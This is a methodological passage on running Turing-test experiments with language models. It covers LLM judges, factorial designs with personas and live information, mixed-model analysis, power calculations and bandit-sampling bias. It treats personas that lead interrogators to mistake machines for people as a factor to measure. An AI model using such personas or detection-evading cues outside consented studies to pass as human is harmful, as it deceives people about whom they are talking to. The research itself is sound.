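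Model judges are useful for a rough first screening of prompts. In *Judging the Judges*, GPT-4o and the human readers ranked the witnesses in the same order, with the best persona first, real people next and ELIZA last. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, both people and models found machines with a persona more convincing than those without. An experimenter with many prompts could reasonably use a model to discard the worst, then test the rest on people.

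The judge should compare pairs or give ratings, because single verdicts like those in Paris leave almost every prompt near 100%. The experimenter should also include a few prompts whose human pass rates are already known. If the judge puts those in the wrong order, as GPTZero probably would, its ranking of new prompts isn't very reliable.

Nobody has shown that AI judges and people agree on small differences between prompts. Repeatedly editing a prompt to score better with an AI judge is also risky, because the edits may exploit the judge's quirks. For example, a GPT-4o judge would keep rewarding informality long after human interrogators had begun to find it forced.

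Models can also help find cues that reveal a witness as an AI. They can explain thousands of verdicts, and their explanations may point to a habit that the experimenter had missed, such as the overly neat answers in the Paris study. The experimenter would still have to remove the suspected cue and see whether human interrogators are fooled more often, because GPT-4o gave roughly the same kinds of reasons as people but often reached different verdicts. *Inverse Turing Bench* analyses its judges' errors in more detail but omits a full list of exploitable cues, partly because developers could tune their models to it.

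Model verdicts shouldn't be used to estimate how often people are deceived. The Paris interrogators accepted 97% of the machines as human, a far higher rate than any language model has achieved with human interrogators in San Diego. Opus errs in the opposite direction, catching machines that fool most people. Model verdicts can also give the wrong size for an effect. The persona lowered d′ by about 1.0 for the human interrogators in *Inverse Turing Bench* and by about 2.1 for Opus, although the machines with and without a persona weren't all the same models.

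### Calibrating a model against people

To estimate human pass rates from a model's verdicts, an experimenter would need both people and the model to judge the same conversations, with enough human verdicts to estimate a pass rate for each combination of witness and prompt. The experimenter could then fit a formula that converts the model's ratings into human pass rates.

The formula would have to predict pass rates for prompts and witness models that weren't used to fit it. If it were tested on new games with the old prompts, it could succeed by reproducing each prompt's average. Matching people's overall accuracy wouldn't be enough either, because an AI judge could pass ELIZA too rarely and a good persona too often and still get the average right.

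A sensible first step would be to adjust the cut-off until the model accepts real people as often as human interrogators do. This would remove most of the problem for GPT-4o, but it wouldn't have helped the Paris interrogators much, because they rated machines above people.

A more modest plan is to keep running human games and use the model's verdicts only to make the estimate more precise. With unlimited free verdicts from the model, a standard statistical correction reduces the number of human games needed by a fraction r², where r is the correlation between the model's verdicts and people's. The published figures for GPT-4o and the live interrogators imply an r of about 0.25, which would reduce the number of games by about 6%. A human reader's verdicts would have a higher correlation, about 0.43, but would still reduce the number by only 18%, because people often disagree about the same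 witness.

A more accurate judge wouldn't necessarily save more, since correctly identifying a machine that fooled the interrogator lowers the judge's correlation with the interrogator's verdicts. *Inverse Turing Bench* reports how often each judge was right but not how often it agreed with the original interrogator. Anyone with the original verdicts could calculate that agreement, which would be a better guide to whether Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.5 can stand in for people.

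Any calibration would also go out of date as developers update the judge and people's ideas about machines change. The experimenter would have to collect new human verdicts from time to time, especially before testing a new kind of witness.

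## Separating the effects in one experiment

No published Turing test has varied the model, the prompt, live information and the interrogator's skill together, and some studies change two of them at once, so their effects can't be separated. In the Turing Hotel, people identified the machines best when they faced the largest model. But Di Maio and colleagues had tailored a personality prompt to each model, so either the model's size or its prompt could explain the result.

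A factorial experiment avoids this problem by combining every level of each factor with every level of the others. Two models, two prompts and two levels of live information make eight witnesses. Four use the persona prompt, and they have the same mix of models and information as the other four. The difference in pass rate between the two groups is therefore the effect of the persona, averaged over models and levels of information.

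### Assigning eight witnesses

To test the effect of model size, the experiment should use a small and a large model from the same open family. The two prompts could be a minimal prompt and a persona. In the low-information condition, the witness gets only the rules. In the high-information condition, it also gets recent news, a clock and a home city, as in the information ablation. Everything else stays the same, including the formula for reply delays.

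People differ in how easy they are to fool, so each interrogator should question several witnesses. Eight games would make a long session, especially if participants also take turns as the human witness. The experimenter can instead divide the witnesses into two sets of four and assign each interrogator to one set at random.

| Set | Model | Prompt | Live information |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Small | Minimal | No |
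| First | Small | Persona | Yes |
| First | Large | Minimal | Yes |
| First | Large | Persona | No |
| Second | Small | Minimal | Yes |
| Second | Small | Persona | No |
| Second | Large | Minimal | No |
| Second | Large | Persona | Yes |

Each set includes each model, prompt and level of information twice, so the experimenter can estimate the effect of every factor, and the interaction between any two of them, by comparing games that the same person played. Only the three-way interaction depends on comparing one group of interrogators with the other. Detecting this interaction would take so many games that little is lost by giving it up.

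Each interrogator also plays one game against ELIZA as a manipulation check. The software shuffles the order of the five games so that practice and tiredness affect all witnesses equally, and it never pairs the same two people twice.

The San Diego three-party study came close to this design. It tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa with each of two prompts, but every language model had live information, and each interrogator was due to meet only one of the two models with the minimal prompt. About a quarter of the participants played fewer than their four games as interrogator, because the software ended a session if it couldn't find a partner within five minutes. According to *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, the software chose the machine only after it had found two people, so the missing games shouldn't have favoured any witness.

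### Measuring and training skill

The same interrogator can't be both trained and untrained, so the experimenter has to study skill by comparing different people. Measuring their skill beforehand is easier than training them. In an earlier session, each interrogator could read 20 pairs of old conversations, one with a person and one with a machine, and pick the person in each pair. The San Diego transcripts are public and would be suitable.

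A short test like this is imprecise. Someone who guesses every answer has about a one-in-four chance of scoring below 8 or above 12. This noise will make the correlation between skill and later accuracy look weaker than it is, and a correlation does not show that skill causes the accuracy.

Training interrogators gives better evidence about cause. After the first 20 pairs, everyone could judge 20 more. A random half of the interrogators would learn the right answer each time, and the other half would read the same conversations without the answers, so the groups would differ only in feedback. Jones and Bergen (2026) suggest giving participants practice with feedback to find out whether they can learn to detect AI.

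If participants take turns as interrogator and witness, training could also change how they write as witnesses. The software should therefore match people at random, so that trained and untrained interrogators face the same mix of human witnesses.

### What to register in advance

This design allows at least seven tests: the effects of the model, the prompt, live information and training, and the three pairwise interactions between model, prompt and live information. Even if none of these effects existed, seven independent tests would have a 30% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. The experimenter should name two or three main comparisons before collecting data, such as the effect of the persona and whether it depends on the model, and call everything else exploratory.

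Registration also makes it harder to leave out disappointing results. Jones and Bergen registered five hypotheses for their 2024 trial and reported that two of them failed.

The registered plan should give the number of games, the rules for excluding games, and how the experimenter will handle foreseeable problems. In the three-party study, for example, Jones and Bergen committed in advance to dropping each interrogator's second game against the persona if interrogators had learned to recognise it.

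A model passes on the 50% standard when interrogators are not significantly better than chance, so a higher p-value makes passing easier. The Bonferroni correction, which researchers often use when they run several tests, raises each p-value so that chance differences are less likely to count as findings. Jones and Bergen therefore did the reverse and halved the p-values. For LLaMa against the students, this lowered the p-value from 0.17 to 0.08, so LLaMa still passed, but more narrowly.

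### The statistical model

The usual way to analyse such an experiment is a logistic mixed model. "Logistic" means that it predicts log-odds, the natural logarithm of a machine's wins divided by its losses. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a win rate of 50%, 1 to about 73%, and −1 to about 27%. "Mixed" means that it combines the effects the experimenter is interested in with random differences between people. For this design, the model could be

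log-odds of a machine win = b₀ + b₁M + b₂P + b₃L + b₄T + b₅MP + b₆ML + b₇PL + b₈PT + u + w.

M, P, L and T stand for model, prompt, live information and interrogator training. Each equals +½ at the higher level (the large model, the persona, live information, a trained interrogator) and −½ at the lower level. This coding makes each of the first four effects an average over the levels of the other factors.

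| Term | What it means |
|---|---|
| b₀ | How well the machines do on average |
| b₁M | The advantage of the large model over the small one |
| b₂P | The advantage of the persona over the minimal prompt |
| b₃L | The advantage of having live information |
| b₄T | The change when the interrogator has had training, which should be negative |
| b₅MP | How much more the persona helps the large model than the small one |
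| b₆ML | How much more live information helps the large model |
| b₇PL | How much more live information helps a witness with the persona |
| b₈PT | How much more the persona helps against trained interrogators |
| u | How easy this interrogator is to fool, compared with others who had the same training |
| w | How unconvincing this human witness is, which helps the machine |

The last two terms, u and w, are the random effects. Each is assumed to follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a width estimated from the data. Without u, the analysis would treat four games by one gullible interrogator as if four different people had been fooled. Without w, it would treat a machine's repeated wins against one curt human witness as if they were wins against different witnesses. Participants who play both roles get a separate value for each, since a sharp interrogator may be a poor witness. The experimenter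 could also let the effect of the persona vary between interrogators.

Jones and Bergen used a simpler analysis for the prompts in the three-party study. It included random effects for the interrogator and the model, but not for the human witness. It also estimated a single persona effect for GPT-4.5 and LLaMa together, so it couldn't show whether the persona helped one model more than the other.

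An experiment that uses only the introverted 19-year-old also can't show how personas in general affect the result, because b₂ measures only the effect of that one prompt. To estimate the general effect, the experimenter would have to write perhaps ten personas, assign them at random and give each its own random effect.

### Does the persona help GPT-4.5 more than LLaMa?

The published counts from the three-party study are enough to estimate this interaction by hand. Jones and Bergen do not report the calculation below. It combines the students and the Prolific workers, and it does not account for each interrogator having played several games.

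| Model | Persona, wins–losses | Log-odds | Minimal prompt, wins–losses | Log-odds | Persona effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 185–69 | 0.986 | 50–91 | −0.599 | 1.585 |
| LLaMa | 139–108 | 0.252 | 47–76 | −0.481 | 0.733 |

The persona multiplied GPT-4.5's odds of winning by about 4.9 and LLaMa's by about 2.1. The interaction is the difference between the two persona effects, 1.585 − 0.733, or about 0.85. To get its standard error, we add up 1 divided by each of the eight counts and take the square root:

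√(1/185 + 1/69 + 1/50 + 1/91 + 1/139 + 1/108 + 1/47 + 1/76) ≈ 0.32.

Dividing 0.85 by 0.32 gives a z of about 2.7, and a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The 95% interval runs from about 0.23 to 1.48, so the persona probably helped GPT-4.5 more, but the extra help could have been slight or very large.

The interaction is fairly similar in the two groups of participants, at 0.93 among the students and 0.72 among the Prolific workers. Neither is significant alone, but their weighted average gives a z of about 2.5. Treating games by the same interrogator as independent probably doesn't exaggerate the result, because most interrogators met both models with the persona, and comparing games by the same person is usually more precise than comparing games by different people. Fitting the full mixed model to the public data would check this. A more serious concern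 is that this comparison wasn't among the registered hypotheses.

If the interaction between model and prompt is real, we can't divide GPT-4.5's 73% into a part due to the model and a part due to the prompt, because the persona helps one model more than the other.

### How many games to play

Suppose we want to compare two win rates, p₁ and p₂. The number of games needed for each is approximately

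n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance (the "power") of finding one that does. To detect a difference between 50% and 60%, we need

7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 385 games per condition.

Detecting 50% against 55% takes about 1,560 games per condition, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

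The 2024 trial had about 100 games for each of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. It would have had only a 30% chance of detecting a true ten-point difference between the models, and could reliably detect only a difference of around 20 points. Jones and Bergen found a four-point difference. They would have needed about 2,450 games with each model to reliably detect a difference that small.

Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they find. With 100 games for each model, a difference has to be at least about 14 points to be significant. If the true difference were ten points, every significant result in GPT-4's favour would overstate it.

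A factorial experiment needs fewer games than separate experiments because each game counts towards every comparison. Of 770 games, 385 have the persona and 385 don't, and each model and each level of information is also used in 385. Three separate experiments with the same power would need 2,310 games.

An interaction is a difference between two differences, so its estimate is twice as uncertain as that of a main effect in the same experiment, and detecting one of the same size takes four times as many games. With 770 games, the experimenter can reliably detect an interaction only if it is at least about 20 points. Detecting a ten-point interaction would take about 3,100 games. The San Diego study had 765 games in the four relevant conditions, and the persona helped GPT-4.5 by 19 points more than LLaMa.

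The effect of training needs a separate calculation because it is measured by comparing different people, and four games by one interrogator are less informative than four games by four interrogators. If the correlation between two games by the same person were 0.1, which is only a guess, the experimenter would need 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3 times as many games. That is about 500 games in each group, with 125 trained and 125 untrained interrogators playing four games each.

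An experiment with 250 interrogators would be enough to detect ten-point effects of all four factors, and one with about 770 would be enough to detect ten-point interactions between the model, the prompt and live information. Including the extra game against ELIZA, and at the rate the San Diego study paid its Prolific workers, the smaller experiment would cost about $4,300 and the larger about $13,200 before fees.

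### When weak witnesses get too few games

In the 2023 public game, Jones and Bergen used Thompson sampling to favour the AI witnesses that were doing well. Before each game, the software drew a random number for every AI witness from a distribution that summarised its record so far, then picked the witness with the highest number.

Giving more games to witnesses that are doing better distorts the scores. Suppose two witnesses each have a true pass rate of 50%. Each plays one game, and then the one that did better plays a third game, or the first witness plays it if they are level. If the first witness failed and the second passed, the first doesn't play again and finishes on 0%. If both failed, the first witness plays again and its expected score is 25%. If the first witness passed, it plays again whatever the second did, and its expected score is 75%. The four combinations of results from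 the first two games are equally likely, so the first witness's overall expected score is (0 + 25 + 75 + 75)/4, or about 44% instead of 50%.

A witness with a lucky start gets more games, which bring its average back down, but one with an unlucky start seldom gets enough games for its average to recover. This example comes from *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017), which proves that many such methods produce the same bias and extends the proof to Thompson sampling.

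The bias is more serious for some witnesses than for others. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) covers a related family of methods and shows that the bias is comparable to ordinary sampling error only when several options tie for best. It is much smaller for a single best option or one that is clearly worse. These results assume a long experiment and don't cover Thompson sampling, but they suggest that the bias hardly affects Dragon's 50% over 855 games. For a witness with only 20 games, the small sample is probably a bigger problem than the bias.

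Adaptive assignment is easy to recognise in a table of results, because the witnesses with the lowest scores also have the fewest games. Unequal numbers of games aren't harmful in themselves. In the three-party study, Jones and Bergen decided in advance to give the minimal prompts about half as many games as the persona. Dividing the same games equally would have reduced the standard error of the interaction only from 0.32 to 0.30.

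An experimenter can still use Thompson sampling to search for a prompt, then run a second experiment with fixed numbers of games to measure how well it does. If there is no money for a second experiment, the software should at least record each witness's chance of selection before every game. The analysis can then give more weight to games whose witness was unlikely to be selected, which removes the bias but makes the estimates less precise.

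### When the best prompt was partly lucky

When several prompts are tested and the best scorer is picked, its score tends to overstate its true pass rate. Suppose ten prompts all have a true pass rate of 30%. If each plays 90 games, the highest score will average about 37% by luck. With 20 games each, it will average about 46%. Someone who reports that score as the winner's pass rate will seem to have found a much better prompt.

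*Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves that choosing the option with the best results biases its average score upward, and so does stopping the experiment when the results look good. Both can occur alongside the downward bias from adaptive assignment, so the net bias can be upward or downward.

The remedy is to choose the prompt with one set of games and report its score from another, as Jones and Bergen did with both Dragon and the three-party persona. Dragon scored 50% in the first set and 54% in the second. The first score came from 855 games, so luck could have raised it only slightly, but the second came from only 100, so a fall of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

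### When a prompt suits one model best

Comparing models can be unfair even when they all have the same prompt. Most witnesses in the public game used GPT-4, for example, so the Dragon prompt may have suited GPT-4 better than GPT-3.5.

Giving each model its own prompt removes that unfairness but mixes the effect of the model with that of the prompt, as in the Turing Hotel. A better solution is to develop one prompt for each model, with the same number of drafts and pilot games, and then test both models with both prompts. If each model does best with its own prompt, part of any lead in a single-prompt comparison came from tuning the prompt to one model. If one model leads with both prompts, the lead is more likely to come from the model itself.

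Alternatively, the models could write the prompts, as ChatGPT did for Segersven and Henttonen. An experimenter could give several models the description of the experiment that the human participants receive and ask each to write a prompt. This would test how well each model can plan an imitation and carry it out.

The wording of a prompt may matter less than what it asks for. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026), AI agents questioned each other to work out whether their partner was a particular model. Paraphrasing the instructions made little difference, but telling the questioner to ignore style and test its partner's abilities had different effects on different models, with the largest on Claude Opus 4.6. No people took part, so this is only indirect evidence about a Turing test. Still, adding a paraphrase of the persona to an experiment would take little work,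 and if it produced a very different win rate, the original result would be hard to generalise.

### When interrogators start to expect machines

Jones and Bergen lost 31% of the games in their public study because of runs of machine partners. You can detect this problem by plotting verdicts against the number of machines the interrogator has just met. If interrogators also become more likely to judge real people to be AI as that number rises, their expectations have changed, though their skill may have changed too.

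In a two-party test, the experimenter can balance the partners so that every four games include two people and two machines. If interrogators find out after each game who their partner was, however, they can keep count and work out the last one. The experimenter should either withhold the answers until the end or assign every partner independently and accept that some interrogators will get several people or several machines in a row. A three-party test avoids the problem because every game includes one person and one machine.

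### When the model changes during the study

The effect of an unannounced model update can be mistaken for the effect of something else that changed between two experiments. GPT-3.5's rise from 14% to 50% may be an example. Requesting a dated version is safer than using a general name such as "gpt-4", and Jones and Bergen did this for the OpenAI models in the five-minute three-party games.

An update to one model during an experiment should suddenly change its win rate while the others stay the same. With only a few games a day, though, the change could take weeks to notice. A quicker check is to send each model the same questions every morning and compare the length and style of its answers from day to day.

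The experimenter should also run all the conditions over the same period. If the persona games took place in March and the minimal-prompt games in May, any change in the model, the news or public opinion about AI could look like an effect of the persona. Even an open model can vary with the company that runs it. Jones and Bergen used LLaMa through the company TogetherAI, in a version whose name ends in "Instruct-Turbo", so someone repeating the experiment would need to know the company and the version.

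### What to report

A reader who wants to compare one Turing test with another, or combine them, needs the following:

- the exact version of each model, the company that ran it, the temperature and the dates of the games
- the full text of every prompt, including news and anything the software added during the chat
- how many prompts the experimenters tried, on which models, and whether the reported games are separate from those used to choose
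- the tools and information each witness had, and the formula for reply delays
- the test format, the time limit, the number of games per person and when interrogators learned the answers
- how the software assigned witnesses, and whether the chances changed as results came in
- who the interrogators and the human witnesses were, what they were told and paid, and any training or earlier experience
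- wins and losses for every witness in every group, including the witnesses that did badly
- the results for ELIZA or another weak opponent and, in a two-party test, the pass rate of real people and d′
- the registered comparisons, any departures from the plan, and the number of games excluded for each reason
- the size of each effect and interaction with its 95% interval, as well as the p-value
- the transcripts and a data file with one row per game, giving anonymous codes for the interrogator and the human witness, the round, the machine and the verdict
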